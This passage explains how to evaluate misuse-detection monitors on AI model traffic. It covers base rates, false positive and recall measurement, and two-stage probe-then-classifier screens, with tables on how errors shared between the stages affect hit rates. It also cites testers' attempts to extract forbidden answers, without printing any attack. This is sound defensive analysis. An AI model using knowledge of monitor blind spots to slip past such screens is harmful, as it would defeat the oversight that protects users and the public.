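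The conversations also have to be independent, so 30,000 messages from a few hundred users would not be enough. Harmful conversations can also be mislabelled as harmless. At a base rate of 0.01%, 30,000 conversations from real traffic include about three harmful ones. A good monitor would flag them, and they would look like false alarms until somebody read them. Alfano and colleagues inspected flagged chunks that their labelling model had marked harmless, in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, and many appeared to be harmful.

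Providers can measure a monitor's false positive rate more easily than outside researchers because they can run it on their own traffic. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so they need to read only the ones the monitor flags. If it flags 0.05% of a million conversations, that leaves 500 to read. Measuring recall would still require searching the other 999,500 for misuse the monitor missed.

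### A cheap screen before a costly one

In Anthropic's two-stage screen, a probe scores every exchange and sends the most suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score combines the log-odds from both, with slightly more weight on the probe. In the December test, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges.

The first stage changes the population that the second one sees. The base rate among escalated exchanges is

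base rate after the screen = φ × recall of the screen ÷ share escalated

If φ is 0.01% and the probe catches 95% of harmful exchanges (an assumed figure), the base rate among escalated exchanges rises to 0.17%. The increase is at most the inverse of the share escalated, which is 18-fold here. Since a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check, the provider can set the first threshold low to keep recall high.

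How much the hit rate improves depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose the second classifier would have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% if it ran on all traffic, but it can flag only exchanges that the probe has escalated. The table varies the share of escalated harmless exchanges that the second classifier also flags.

| | Escalated harmless exchanges also flagged | Overall false positive rate | Hit rate at 0.1% | Hit rate at 0.01% |
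|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier alone | – | 1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Independent mistakes | 1% | 0.055% | 61% | 13% |
| Some shared mistakes | 10% | 0.55% | 13% | 1.5% |
| Same mistakes | 18% | 1% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

In the last row, the probe escalates everything the second classifier would flag. The two stages together therefore flag exactly what the second would flag alone, so the probe saves computing but does not improve any decisions. Some overlap is likely, because a harmless question about toxins gets a high score from both. Correcting for a prior shift would not solve this, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are not typical of harmless exchanges in general.

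Cunningham and colleagues compared how different monitors ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain forbidden answers. They found that the rankings of a probe and a text classifier were less alike than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also let fewer attacks succeed.

In Google's version, Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and consult a language model only for the roughly 8% of prompts in between. The combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the error bars overlap. But a very high score flags the prompt immediately, so the language model can't correct false alarms in that range.

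Cunningham and colleagues ranked attempts at misuse, so their comparison is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. A provider could study shared false alarms by comparing the second classifier's flag rate on harmless exchanges that the probe escalated with its rate on a random sample of harmless exchanges.
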